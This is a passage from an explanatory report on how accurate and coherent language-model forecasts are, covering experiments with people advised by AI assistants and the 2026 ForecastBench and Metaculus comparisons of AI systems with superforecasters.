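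This profit also measures how inexact the answers must be. A profit of 0.011 means that at least one of the probabilities must change by 1.1 percentage points or more to make the set coherent. This minimum change averaged 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI and the most coherent of the 15, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding to four decimals could account for at most 0.005 points, so even the most coherent model's answers typically contradicted each other well before the last digit.

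The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by 150% tomorrow would be perfectly coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar found that adding irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", to questions for GPT-OSS-120B made the contradictions worse, in some cases about ten times worse. The largest increases came when the user mentioned an uninformed hunch that the chance was around 70% or said they felt optimistic. If such a remark pulls every answer upwards, the model raises its estimates for both an event and its opposite, which cannot both become more likely. The shipping manager should therefore avoid typing in her own guess before she asks. If the model's answer moves towards her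 guess, their agreement will be weaker evidence than she thinks.

GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were nearly coherent when it received all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt. That helps only users who think to ask for the related probabilities, and most people who want to know about a strike will ask just one question.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found a similar effect with 20 short character sketches. One describes Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher. He can't be more likely to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club than to drive a long-haul truck. Yet when Jhang asked about each statement separately, GPT-OSS-120B rated such combinations an average of 9.6 points higher than the less likely part alone, and the small open model Qwen3-8B rated them 13 points higher. When the statements appeared in the same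 prompt, both models on average rated the combination lower than the less likely part, as they should.

The newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, didn't make this error on average, but the gap between their two answers still shifted by 2.3 to 3.4 points depending on whether the questions came separately or together. GPT-OSS-120B made large errors even though it had been the most coherent model about stock returns. Passing a consistency test on one kind of question is evidently weak evidence that a model will be consistent on another.

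### What averaging and recalibration can fix

Averaging several runs removes some of the noise when a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the runs vary independently around the model's typical answer with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, as in the Polymarket test. The noise then adds 0.041², or about 0.0017, to the expected Brier score of a single run. Averaging five runs cuts that addition to a fifth, which lowers the expected score by about 0.0013. A user would need to average about 67 runs to bring the standard deviation of the average down to half a point.

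Averaging a model's answers cannot remove an error that every run shares. Andrews and Sarkar found that averaging up to five answers reduced incoherence only modestly, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs. Getting 73% every time shows that the model is consistent, but it is only weak evidence that 73% is right.

Asking for several estimates in one answer is not a good substitute for separate runs, because the model produces each estimate with the earlier ones in its context. Jhang gave models probability problems with a calculable answer and compared a single estimate with a weighted average of five. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the five-estimate format raised the average error by about one percentage point, from almost zero.

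Recalibration can correct shared errors if they follow a pattern. The usual method converts each probability f to log-odds and fits a straight line on questions whose outcomes are known:

log-odds of new forecast = a + b × log-odds of f.

If b is below 1, the correction pulls forecasts towards 50%, and if it is above 1, it pushes them away. The constant a raises or lowers them all. With a at 0 and b at 0.8, for example, 73% becomes 69% and 95% becomes 91%. As long as b is positive, the correction changes the percentages but not the order of the forecasts, so it can't fix a model that fails to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

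On the forecasting platform Metaculus, this kind of recalibration improved the Brier scores of AI forecasting bots by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The first gain is about 18 times the Brier penalty for stating 73% when the true chance is 70%. A forecaster would gain as much by removing an error of nearly 13 percentage points from every forecast. If events that a bot puts at 73% happen only 60% of the time, correcting that improves its score far more than any choice about decimal places. However, a correction fitted to one set of questions can make forecasts worse on another set where the bot errs in the opposite direction.

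## Forecasters and other users advised by a language model

Someone who asks a language model for a forecast usually gets an argument along with the number, and can question it, which a judge can't do with a risk score. The conversation may help people notice a bad estimate, or it may make the estimate more persuasive.

### Three assistants and six questions

Schoenegger and colleagues used the prompt that asked for two decimal places in an experiment on 21 November 2023. The 991 participants forecast six quantities for December, such as the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea, about five weeks ahead. The ten most accurate participants had a chance at one of three $100 prizes.

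Everyone had to open a chat window and send at least one message. One group used GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, with the superforecaster prompt. A second group used the same model with instructions to ignore past frequencies, take extreme views and pose as an accurate forecaster. The control group used DaVinci-003, a much weaker model, with instructions not to give forecasts.

The researchers also asked the first two assistants for forecasts without a human user. The table shows the errors in those forecasts and then the average error of the people in each group. The human errors are in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question, and the researchers trimmed extreme values before averaging.

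| Question | Good assistant's own miss | Overconfident assistant's own miss | Users' error, good assistant | Users' error, overconfident assistant | Users' error, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Migrants arriving by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 2.10 | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
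| AI papers posted in December | −55% | +322% | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The good assistant's own forecast was more accurate than the overconfident assistant's on every question, but its users were not reliably more accurate. Average error across the six questions was 0.68 with the good assistant, 0.64 with the overconfident one and 0.89 in the control group. Error was thus 24% lower than in the control group with the good assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

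One question, about the bitcoin network's hash rate, had a large effect on this result. The hash rate measures the network's computing power, and many people apparently confused it with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The median forecast was about 100,000 times higher among users of the overconfident assistant, which put them closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant's users beat the control group by 41% and the overconfident assistant's users by 29%, and the difference between the two assistants becomes statistically significant.

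Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to drop the question, and they present this analysis as exploratory. The confusion is a sensible reason for dropping it. But the overconfident assistant's users also did better on the stock index and flights questions, so each assistant's users did better on three of the six questions. Because everyone answered the same six questions, the study can't show which assistant's users would do better on a new set, even with 991 participants.

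### How a bad assistant can help

An assistant whose estimates are wrong by a factor of nearly six can still reduce users' average error if many of them have no idea of the right scale. Suppose 10,000 migrants arrive and the assistant's estimate is 471% too high, at about 57,000. A user who would have guessed a million does far better by copying that estimate, while one who would have guessed 12,000 does far worse. Because wild guesses add so much to the average error, the first user's gain can outweigh the losses of many people like the second.

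The results fit this explanation. The researchers also calculated the error of each group's median forecast, because a few wild guesses barely affect a median. Leaving out the hash rate, that error was 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the overconfident assistant. The overconfident assistant lowered the average person's error but nearly doubled the error of the group's median forecast. The researchers also note that most of its users' advantage came from having fewer errors at the study's cap on extreme values.

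This kind of help probably doesn't carry over to probabilities, because a probability can't be too high by a factor of 100 unless the true chance is tiny. If the true chance is 70%, a person with no idea who says 50% adds 0.04 to her expected Brier score. If an overconfident assistant leads her to say 95% instead, she adds 0.0625. The experiment included three probability questions, but people answered them before the main forecasts, as a test of skill.

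By that test, skilled forecasters gained as much from the assistants as unskilled ones did. But the test was crude, since one of its three questions was whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would occur anywhere in the world within about six weeks, which is practically certain.

### How closely did people follow the assistant?

Schoenegger and colleagues report no measure of how much people relied on the model's advice. They didn't ask for a forecast before the conversation, so nobody can calculate the weight of advice, which Liu and Sinchaisri could do for the players in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. People had to send the model only one message, and some may never have asked it for a number.

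The results are mixed on whether users adopted the assistants' numbers. The overconfident assistant made the median forecast worse, so a fair number of its users must have moved towards its numbers. But on the hash rate, most users of the good assistant can't have adopted its direct forecast. That forecast was about half the true value, and the overconfident assistant's was about one and a half times the true value. If people had copied these figures, the two groups' medians would have differed by a factor of about three instead of 100,000. The good assistant's answers varied between conversations, so it may have given some users other numbers.

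### No group worked alone

People in the experiment forecast better with GPT-4-Turbo than with a weak model that refused to forecast. Every group had an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4-Turbo is better than no assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues chose this control so that all participants would spend some effort on a chat, and they thought the weak model gave people little advantage. But it may have distracted or misled them, in which case part of the 24% to 28% difference arose because the weak model made the control group's forecasts worse. The researchers acknowledge that their assistants could even be worse than none, although they consider it unlikely.

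Later papers sometimes omit this distinction. For example, *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) describes the experiment as showing that people with an AI outperformed people working alone.

The control model was weaker and also gave no forecasts, so the gain might come from the forecasts, from GPT-4-Turbo's better general knowledge or from the extra thought that a good conversation prompts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the experiment does not isolate the mechanism. A fourth group with a GPT-4-Turbo assistant that refused to forecast would have helped separate these explanations.

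The experiment also used an old model, GPT-4-Turbo, which had no internet access and whose training data stopped in April 2023, seven months before people consulted it about the rouble. Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on one leading benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Users who give a more accurate model only as much weight as people gave GPT-4-Turbo may now rely on it too little.

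Schoenegger and colleagues expected forecasting to develop somewhat as chess did. For about ten years, a human and a computer together could beat either alone, until human help no longer improved the computer's play. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports one case that may already be past that point. In a tournament to predict the success of new ventures, averaging the best human's judgements with the best model's gave a worse result than using the model's alone. But the average was calculated afterwards from separate predictions, and a person who talks to a model might use it more selectively.

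### A pilot with newer models

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, compared twelve teams without AI to fourteen that had one of four models, the best of which were GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. Teams of three discussed live questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each member then gave a probability. The questions resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. After the sessions, Ming sorted the people with a model into three groups by how they had used it.

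| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess of their own | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone | none | 0.055 |

The people who checked a guess scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time, so they must often have been confident and wrong. Ming attributes this to their using the model to reinforce what they already thought. The nine who reasoned with the model beat the average of the models alone and came close to the market's score of 0.035.

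Ming calls the study preliminary, and the comparison between styles is its weakest part. Ming didn't assign the styles, so the nine successful people may have been better forecasters to begin with. They scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, and among the people without a model, those traits were associated with greater accuracy. Some of the nine also worked together as teammates, so their results provide less evidence than nine independent cases would.

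The comparison between people with and without a model avoids this problem. Weighting the three styles by the number of people in each gives an average of 0.136 for everyone who had a model, against 0.147 for those who had none. A difference that small could easily be chance. On average, people gained very little from models that scored 0.055 on their own. The people who mostly adopted the model's answers scored 0.104, but even the worst of the four models scored 0.071, so these people can't have copied the answers faithfully.

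Another 30 people in the pilot used a model that asked questions but gave no answers. Those who would probably have copied its answers, had it given any, scored 0.149, about the same as people without a model. This is weak but useful evidence that the assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' control group, which gave no forecasts, may have been roughly equivalent to no assistant.

### Moving towards the model's guess

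Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each and asked for their probabilities before and after they talked to GPT-3.5. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the model had chosen the right one for three of each person's four questions. Participants knew only that it was correct most of the time.

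After people talked to the model, the probability they gave to its guess rose from 53% to 81%. They moved towards the guess whether it was right or wrong, but they moved further when it was right. The average shift in log-odds was 1.51 for right guesses and 0.80 for wrong ones. Those shifts would take someone who began at 53% to about 84% for a right guess and 72% for a wrong one.

So people could tell right guesses from wrong ones to some extent, partly because the model didn't always stick to its original guess. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the guess had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the correct answer. In 40 others, people noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its responses. Looking for contradictions will presumably work less well with newer models that contradict themselves less.

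People gave the model's guess an average probability of 81%, which is a little high for a guess that is right 75% of the time. They would still have done better by copying it, because they departed from it on the wrong occasions often enough to lower their own accuracy to 71%. The radiologists who saw suggested categories for mammograms had the same difficulty judging when to depart from them.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's guess than the other participants did and were right more often when that guess was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not reliably better.

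### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better sources. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Some earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer.

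On average, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Their final accuracy was 74%, or 73% for those who also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues think people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims leading up to it. A wrong answer can contain many correct statements, and confirming a statement that would appear just as often in a right answer doesn't help the reader judge whether the answer is right.

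If the shipping manager raised her model's 73% after confirming a fact it had cited, such as the date the dockers' contract expires, she would count the same evidence twice, because the 73% already takes that fact into account.

Ten more people answered the same questions with web searches and no AI. They averaged 73%, practically the same as the others, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with the AI, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

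That pattern is consistent with the AI's answer pulling nearly everyone towards its own 75%, which would help the weakest researchers and hold back the strongest. But these ten were recruited separately, and ten people are too few to establish the average or the spread. The study also had no group that searched first and saw the AI's answer afterwards, which would show more directly whether the order matters.

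### A long explanation and a hidden probability

People judge a model's answer partly by how it sounds. In an experiment reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people estimated the chance that a model's answer to a factual question was correct. The researchers could read the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, or to the statement that its answer was true. The participants saw only the question, the answer and the model's explanation.

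One way to measure how well someone separates right answers from wrong ones is to take one of each at random and see how often the right answer gets the higher probability. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. The internal confidence of the three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People gave the right answer the higher probability only 59% to 60% of the time. The models' explanations didn't convey all the useful information about reliability that their internal confidence contained.

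People also overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A person who expected a model to do as well as it normally does would therefore have overestimated it. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a generally high opinion of a model wouldn't affect that.

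In another experiment, with 179 different people, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations (medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made people more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), which made them more confident than a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate was 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

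People rated an answer as much less likely to be right when the model wrote that it was "not sure" than when it wrote that it was "sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's probabilities were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

Yet people's answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate in those cases. In the experiments with those questions, 82% of their answers agreed with the model's. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, and it would have been right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. These people overestimated the model's accuracy, but they would still have been right slightly more often if they had always followed it. Overestimating a model's accuracy therefore doesn't prove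 that someone should follow it less.

A percentage forecast avoids part of this problem because it gives the model's uncertainty as a number. The user still has to decide whether to believe that number, and a long, fluent rationale may increase her confidence in it without making it more accurate. Even people who build forecasting systems find this hard to judge. Dhawka and colleagues interviewed 15 prize-winning builders of forecasting bots and found that they often tested their bots piecemeal and added complexity that didn't help.

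### Did experienced forecasters move towards the models?

People in experiments have to look at a model's answer, whereas forecasters elsewhere can ignore it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that language models had influenced forecasts on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's combined forecast from before November with its forecast after January to see whether it had moved towards the average forecast of three language models.

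It had, slightly, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasts should move towards the truth as news comes in, and a model that is any good will also be closer to the truth. Spiro therefore fitted

change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − old forecast) + c × (models' forecast − old forecast),

where c is the share of the gap between the community and the models that the community closed, apart from its movement towards the outcome. It works much like a weight of advice. The estimate was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If the models were 30 points above the community, the estimate implies a shift of 0.7 points, and the top of the interval implies 2.2 points.

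The study therefore found no reliable sign that these forecasters moved towards the models' forecasts, but it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The models were also not available at the time. Spiro collected forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2025, when their training data may have included some of the outcomes, and the ChatGPT of early 2023 may have produced quite different forecasts.

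Metaculus forecasters are also a poor guide to other users. On a larger set of 568 questions, their combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best of the three models (lower is better), so they had good reason to ignore the models. A combined forecast based on the median would also hide any minority who copied the models.

### Giving up a dollar because of a prediction

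People may respond to an AI's prediction even when they don't see it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four studies with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. In the main version, Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the participant will take both. The AI makes its prediction before the participant chooses, so the choice can't change what is in Box B.

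Taking both boxes yields one dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B holds. In the first study, 41% of people nevertheless took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined the contents. In the second study, the shares were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% with a random process. Across both studies, the odds of giving up the sure dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI. The researchers used no real predictions and told participants nothing about the AI's accuracy.

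Naito and Shirado calculate that this reduced people's earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. The range is wide because giving up the dollar loses a quarter of the $4 available when Box B is full, but all of the available money when it is empty. They compare earnings with those of a group in which everyone takes both boxes, so the estimate includes losses by people who would have given up the dollar without any AI.

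Giving up the dollar can be rational if, as some philosophers argue, a person should treat her own choice as evidence of what the predictor foresaw. On this view, if the predictor is right with probability q, taking only Box B has an expected value of 3q dollars and taking both has an expected value of 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars, so taking only Box B is better when q is above two-thirds. In the second study, people put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, so even on this view the typical participant should have taken both boxes. Those who took only Box B did not give reliably higher estimates of the AI's accuracy than those who took both.

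In the last study, people played five rounds against an AI that always made the same prediction. When it always predicted that they would take both boxes, the share taking only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 31% in the last one. Naito and Shirado interpret this as an effect that survives the AI's repeated failures. However, the prediction was right whenever someone took both boxes, so many participants had seen the AI predict fairly well by the end.

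The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In the third study, people read about everyday situations with the same structure, such as a job interview. They gave up the sure benefit in 11% of cases when nobody had predicted their behaviour, 27% when an AI had and 37% when a human expert had. Psychologists' label experiments mostly found the opposite order for factual estimates, but people tend to prefer humans for more personal tasks, such as predicting what a particular person will do.

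## What the 2026 tests of AI forecasters against superforecasters measured

AI forecasters have improved greatly since the 2023 experiment with GPT-4-Turbo. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus each compared the best AI forecasters with selected humans and found little difference. The institute runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, and its president is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who coined the term "superforecaster". Metaculus holds tournaments for bots and professional forecasters.

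### Questions that nobody can answer yet

The quickest way to test a forecasting model is a backtest, in which researchers ask it about past events and check its answers at once. This is fair only if the model has no access to the outcomes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model's training cutoff date is usually an estimate, and that later rounds of training can add newer information. A model that searches the web may also find an old article that someone updated after the event. If a model with a true Brier score of 0.12 had access to the answers to one question in five, it would appear to score 0.096, about the superforecasters' level on ForecastBench.

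Asking about future events avoids this leakage, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that researchers may then have to wait months or years for the results. ForecastBench uses this method. Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from public data series on subjects such as share prices, inflation and political violence. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a month than its recent average. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from 7 days to ten years ahead.

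The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would kill or injure at least 100 uniformed personnel by a certain date. Forecasters give one probability for each, and in the main ranking they can see the market's estimate from ten days earlier.

The first round was in July 2024, so no forecast for three, five or ten years ahead can resolve before July 2027. A new system has a much shorter record. It enters the main ranking 50 days after submission, when only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts have come due. A preliminary ranking, which uses only dataset questions, typically includes it after about 10 days, when only its 7-day forecasts have come due. Market questions with distant deadlines add little to these early results, and those that resolve early are unusual. For example, a question on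 whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes.

### Comparing people and machines on different questions

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters made forecasts for the institute on a set of 200 questions. The AI systems that now match them answered different questions, which may have been easier or harder, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty.

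For a market question, the adjustment subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the market price is 60%, a forecaster says 70% and the event happens, the forecaster's squared error is 0.09, the market's is 0.16 and the adjusted score is −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model in which each squared error is the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question. Suppose the superforecasters beat an older AI by 0.02 on the 2024 questions, and a newer AI beats that older AI by 0.02 on the 2026 questions. Under the model, the newer AI and the superforecasters are then equally accurate, although they never answered the same question.

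This assumes that the older AI is as good in 2026 as it was in 2024 and that a hard question is equally hard for everyone, and neither is certain. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty a year after its training data ends. It therefore has to link 2024 to 2026 through several models, and an error in any link affects the final comparison. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) acknowledged that GPT-4.5 already had no questions in common with the superforecasters.

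### What a score of 68.9 means

The institute reports accuracy as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100 and a forecast of 50% on every question scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the index figures below as they stood in the autumn. The Brier scores follow from the formula.

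| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.0967 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 | 0.0973 |
| General public | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models with no special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

The superforecasters lead the best AI by 0.0006 on the Brier scale, less than the 0.0009 a forecaster loses by stating 73% when the true chance is 70%.

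The 68.9 is the score of the superforecasters' median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's, but Harford attributes it to the typical superforecaster. He explains that someone would get this score by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. He concludes that humans and ordinary language models are much closer to guessing than to perfection. This is too harsh, because nobody can reach 100 when events are uncertain. If every event had a true chance of either 89% or 11%, a forecaster who knew those chances exactly would score only about 69.

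The index also can't be compared across dates. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed since 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the fall to a rise in the market's average squared error across all resolved questions, which the institute adds to adjusted scores to make them look like ordinary ones. The superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173 throughout. In April the market's average was about 0.056, which gave them a score of 0.039 and an index of 80.3. By August newly resolved questions had raised the average to 0.077, which gave them a score of 0.060 and an index of 75.6.

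Kučinskas and colleagues originally wrote that forecasters do best on the index by reporting their true beliefs. A reader objected that for a single question, the index depends on the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, which, as Kolassa points out, rewards forecasts of 0 or 1. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed and published a correction. The index and the average Brier score still produce the same rankings, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

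### The claim of likely parity

When ForecastBench began in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every language model. By autumn 2025 the best model still trailed them, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081, and the Forecasting Research Institute projected from the trend that models would reach parity in November 2026. On 16 July 2026, the institute announced that AI had likely already done so, with systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

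The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters the results and combines forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews the reasoning and gives the final number. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. AI had caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 submissions ranked above them on those questions in the preliminary table.

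"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the institute could not rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. This doesn't establish that the system and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because a small or noisy sample can produce a p-value that high even when accuracy differs.

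Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, which is a small sample. Dominus calculated a 95% interval of −0.035 to −0.002 for their adjusted score. That margin of about 0.017 in either direction is nearly as large as the gap between superforecasters and the best model a year earlier. The superforecasters also had 521 resolved dataset forecasts, but these are not all independent. They include the same questions at several horizons, and whether a price is higher after 90 days depends partly on whether it was higher after 30.

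The institute listed the main weaknesses: it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and questions that resolve later could change the ranking. It also wrote that the results are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them.

It promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would allow a comparison on the same questions without extrapolation. In October, Harford said those forecasts were still being gathered. No results seem to have appeared by early December, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) was still citing the July announcement on 19 November. The first results will again cover only the shortest horizons.

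### Objections from a company that sells forecasts

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days after the announcement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with AI, but several of its objections have merit.

Good Judgment objects first that the 2024 exercise didn't show superforecasters at their best. They forecast once, largely alone, and with little chance to update, whereas the company has them discuss questions and revise their answers. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April, the company adds that they faced many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people answering each one. It normally uses at least 16. The objection is fair, since the AI systems matched a quick group estimate and not the best that superforecasters can produce.

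The company also disputes the institute's view that market questions often call for judgement about novel events. It points to questions on whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, which a forecaster can approach with sports and climate data. Dominus's analysis partly supports this, since the market's forecasts for half of these market questions were within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for judgement.

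A third objection is that AI developers now know which data series the dataset questions come from and can tune their systems to those series, which the superforecasters couldn't do in 2024. That wouldn't make the forecasts less accurate on ForecastBench, but it makes the results a weaker guide to questions from other sources.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* cites a respondent to the institute's survey who noted that, with enough systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. The highest-ranked of many systems has usually been somewhat lucky, and its advantage tends to shrink on later questions. Something like this happened in the preliminary table, where four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 but only one did in April. The later results are harder to attribute to luck,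 because 17 submissions passed the superforecasters on dataset questions and three developers reached rough parity overall.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The company contrasts this with its own forecasters, who gave a 100% chance of a rate cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but one such success is very weak evidence. With the market at 92%, a correct 100% forecast beats the market's Brier score by 0.0064, while a wrong one does worse by 0.154, enough to cancel the gain from 24 correct forecasts. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so 24 correct forecasts would take three years.

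### Did anyone beat the market price?

Reliance on markets is also a problem for ForecastBench, as the institute reported in 2025. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the market estimates in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. They concluded that staying close to the market estimates gives good scores but reveals little about a model's own ability, and they keep a separate ranking for models that don't see the estimates. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't mention the problem again.

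The following month, Dominus used 423,396 resolved forecasts to measure how much entries improved on the market. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests.

The test used the price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus's opening describes it as the price the forecasters saw. They saw a price from ten days earlier, which was less accurate. On the 3,175 questions where both are known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard because entrants in the main ranking can use tools and so could look it up. But someone who copied the price in the prompt would also fail this test.

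A forecaster who copied that price would have got an index of 70.9 in August, according to Dominus, which is a fairer baseline for measuring what forecasters added to it. On market questions, the superforecasters had an index of 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. Of the 273 entries in the main ranking, 204 scored no better than copying the price would have.

The best two entries may really have beaten even the newer price. Taken alone, the superforecasters' result has a p-value of 0.017 and Cassi's has one of 0.004. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters but not for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out because it had scored so well on largely the same questions.

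The institute ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than saying 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher still by copying the price exactly, much as the people who consulted GPT-3.5 would have done better by copying its guesses. These were plain models without search tools, so a system like Cassi's would presumably need the price less.

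In August, 67% of the forecasts from one highly ranked system were within half a percentage point of a market price. The system may have copied the prices, but good forecasters also often agree on questions that are nearly settled. Copying isn't necessarily a fault, since a forecaster who knows that a market is accurate should give it a lot of weight. The superforecasters saw the same prices and mentioned them in their reasoning. But if the system did rely on market prices, it may be less accurate on questions without a market, which probably include the shipping manager's question about dock strikes.

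### Metaculus's professionals and bots

Metaculus avoids some of these problems by giving people and bots the same questions at about the same time. *FutureEval spring results* describes the tournament of early 2026, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered 99 questions that resolved between January and May. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

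Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so they hadn't qualified through luck on the 99 that counted. It then compared the two teams' combined forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

using the probability each team gave to the outcome that occurred. Zero means a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column of the table translates each average score into the probability that the bots would have given an outcome to which the professionals gave 70%. The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

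| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
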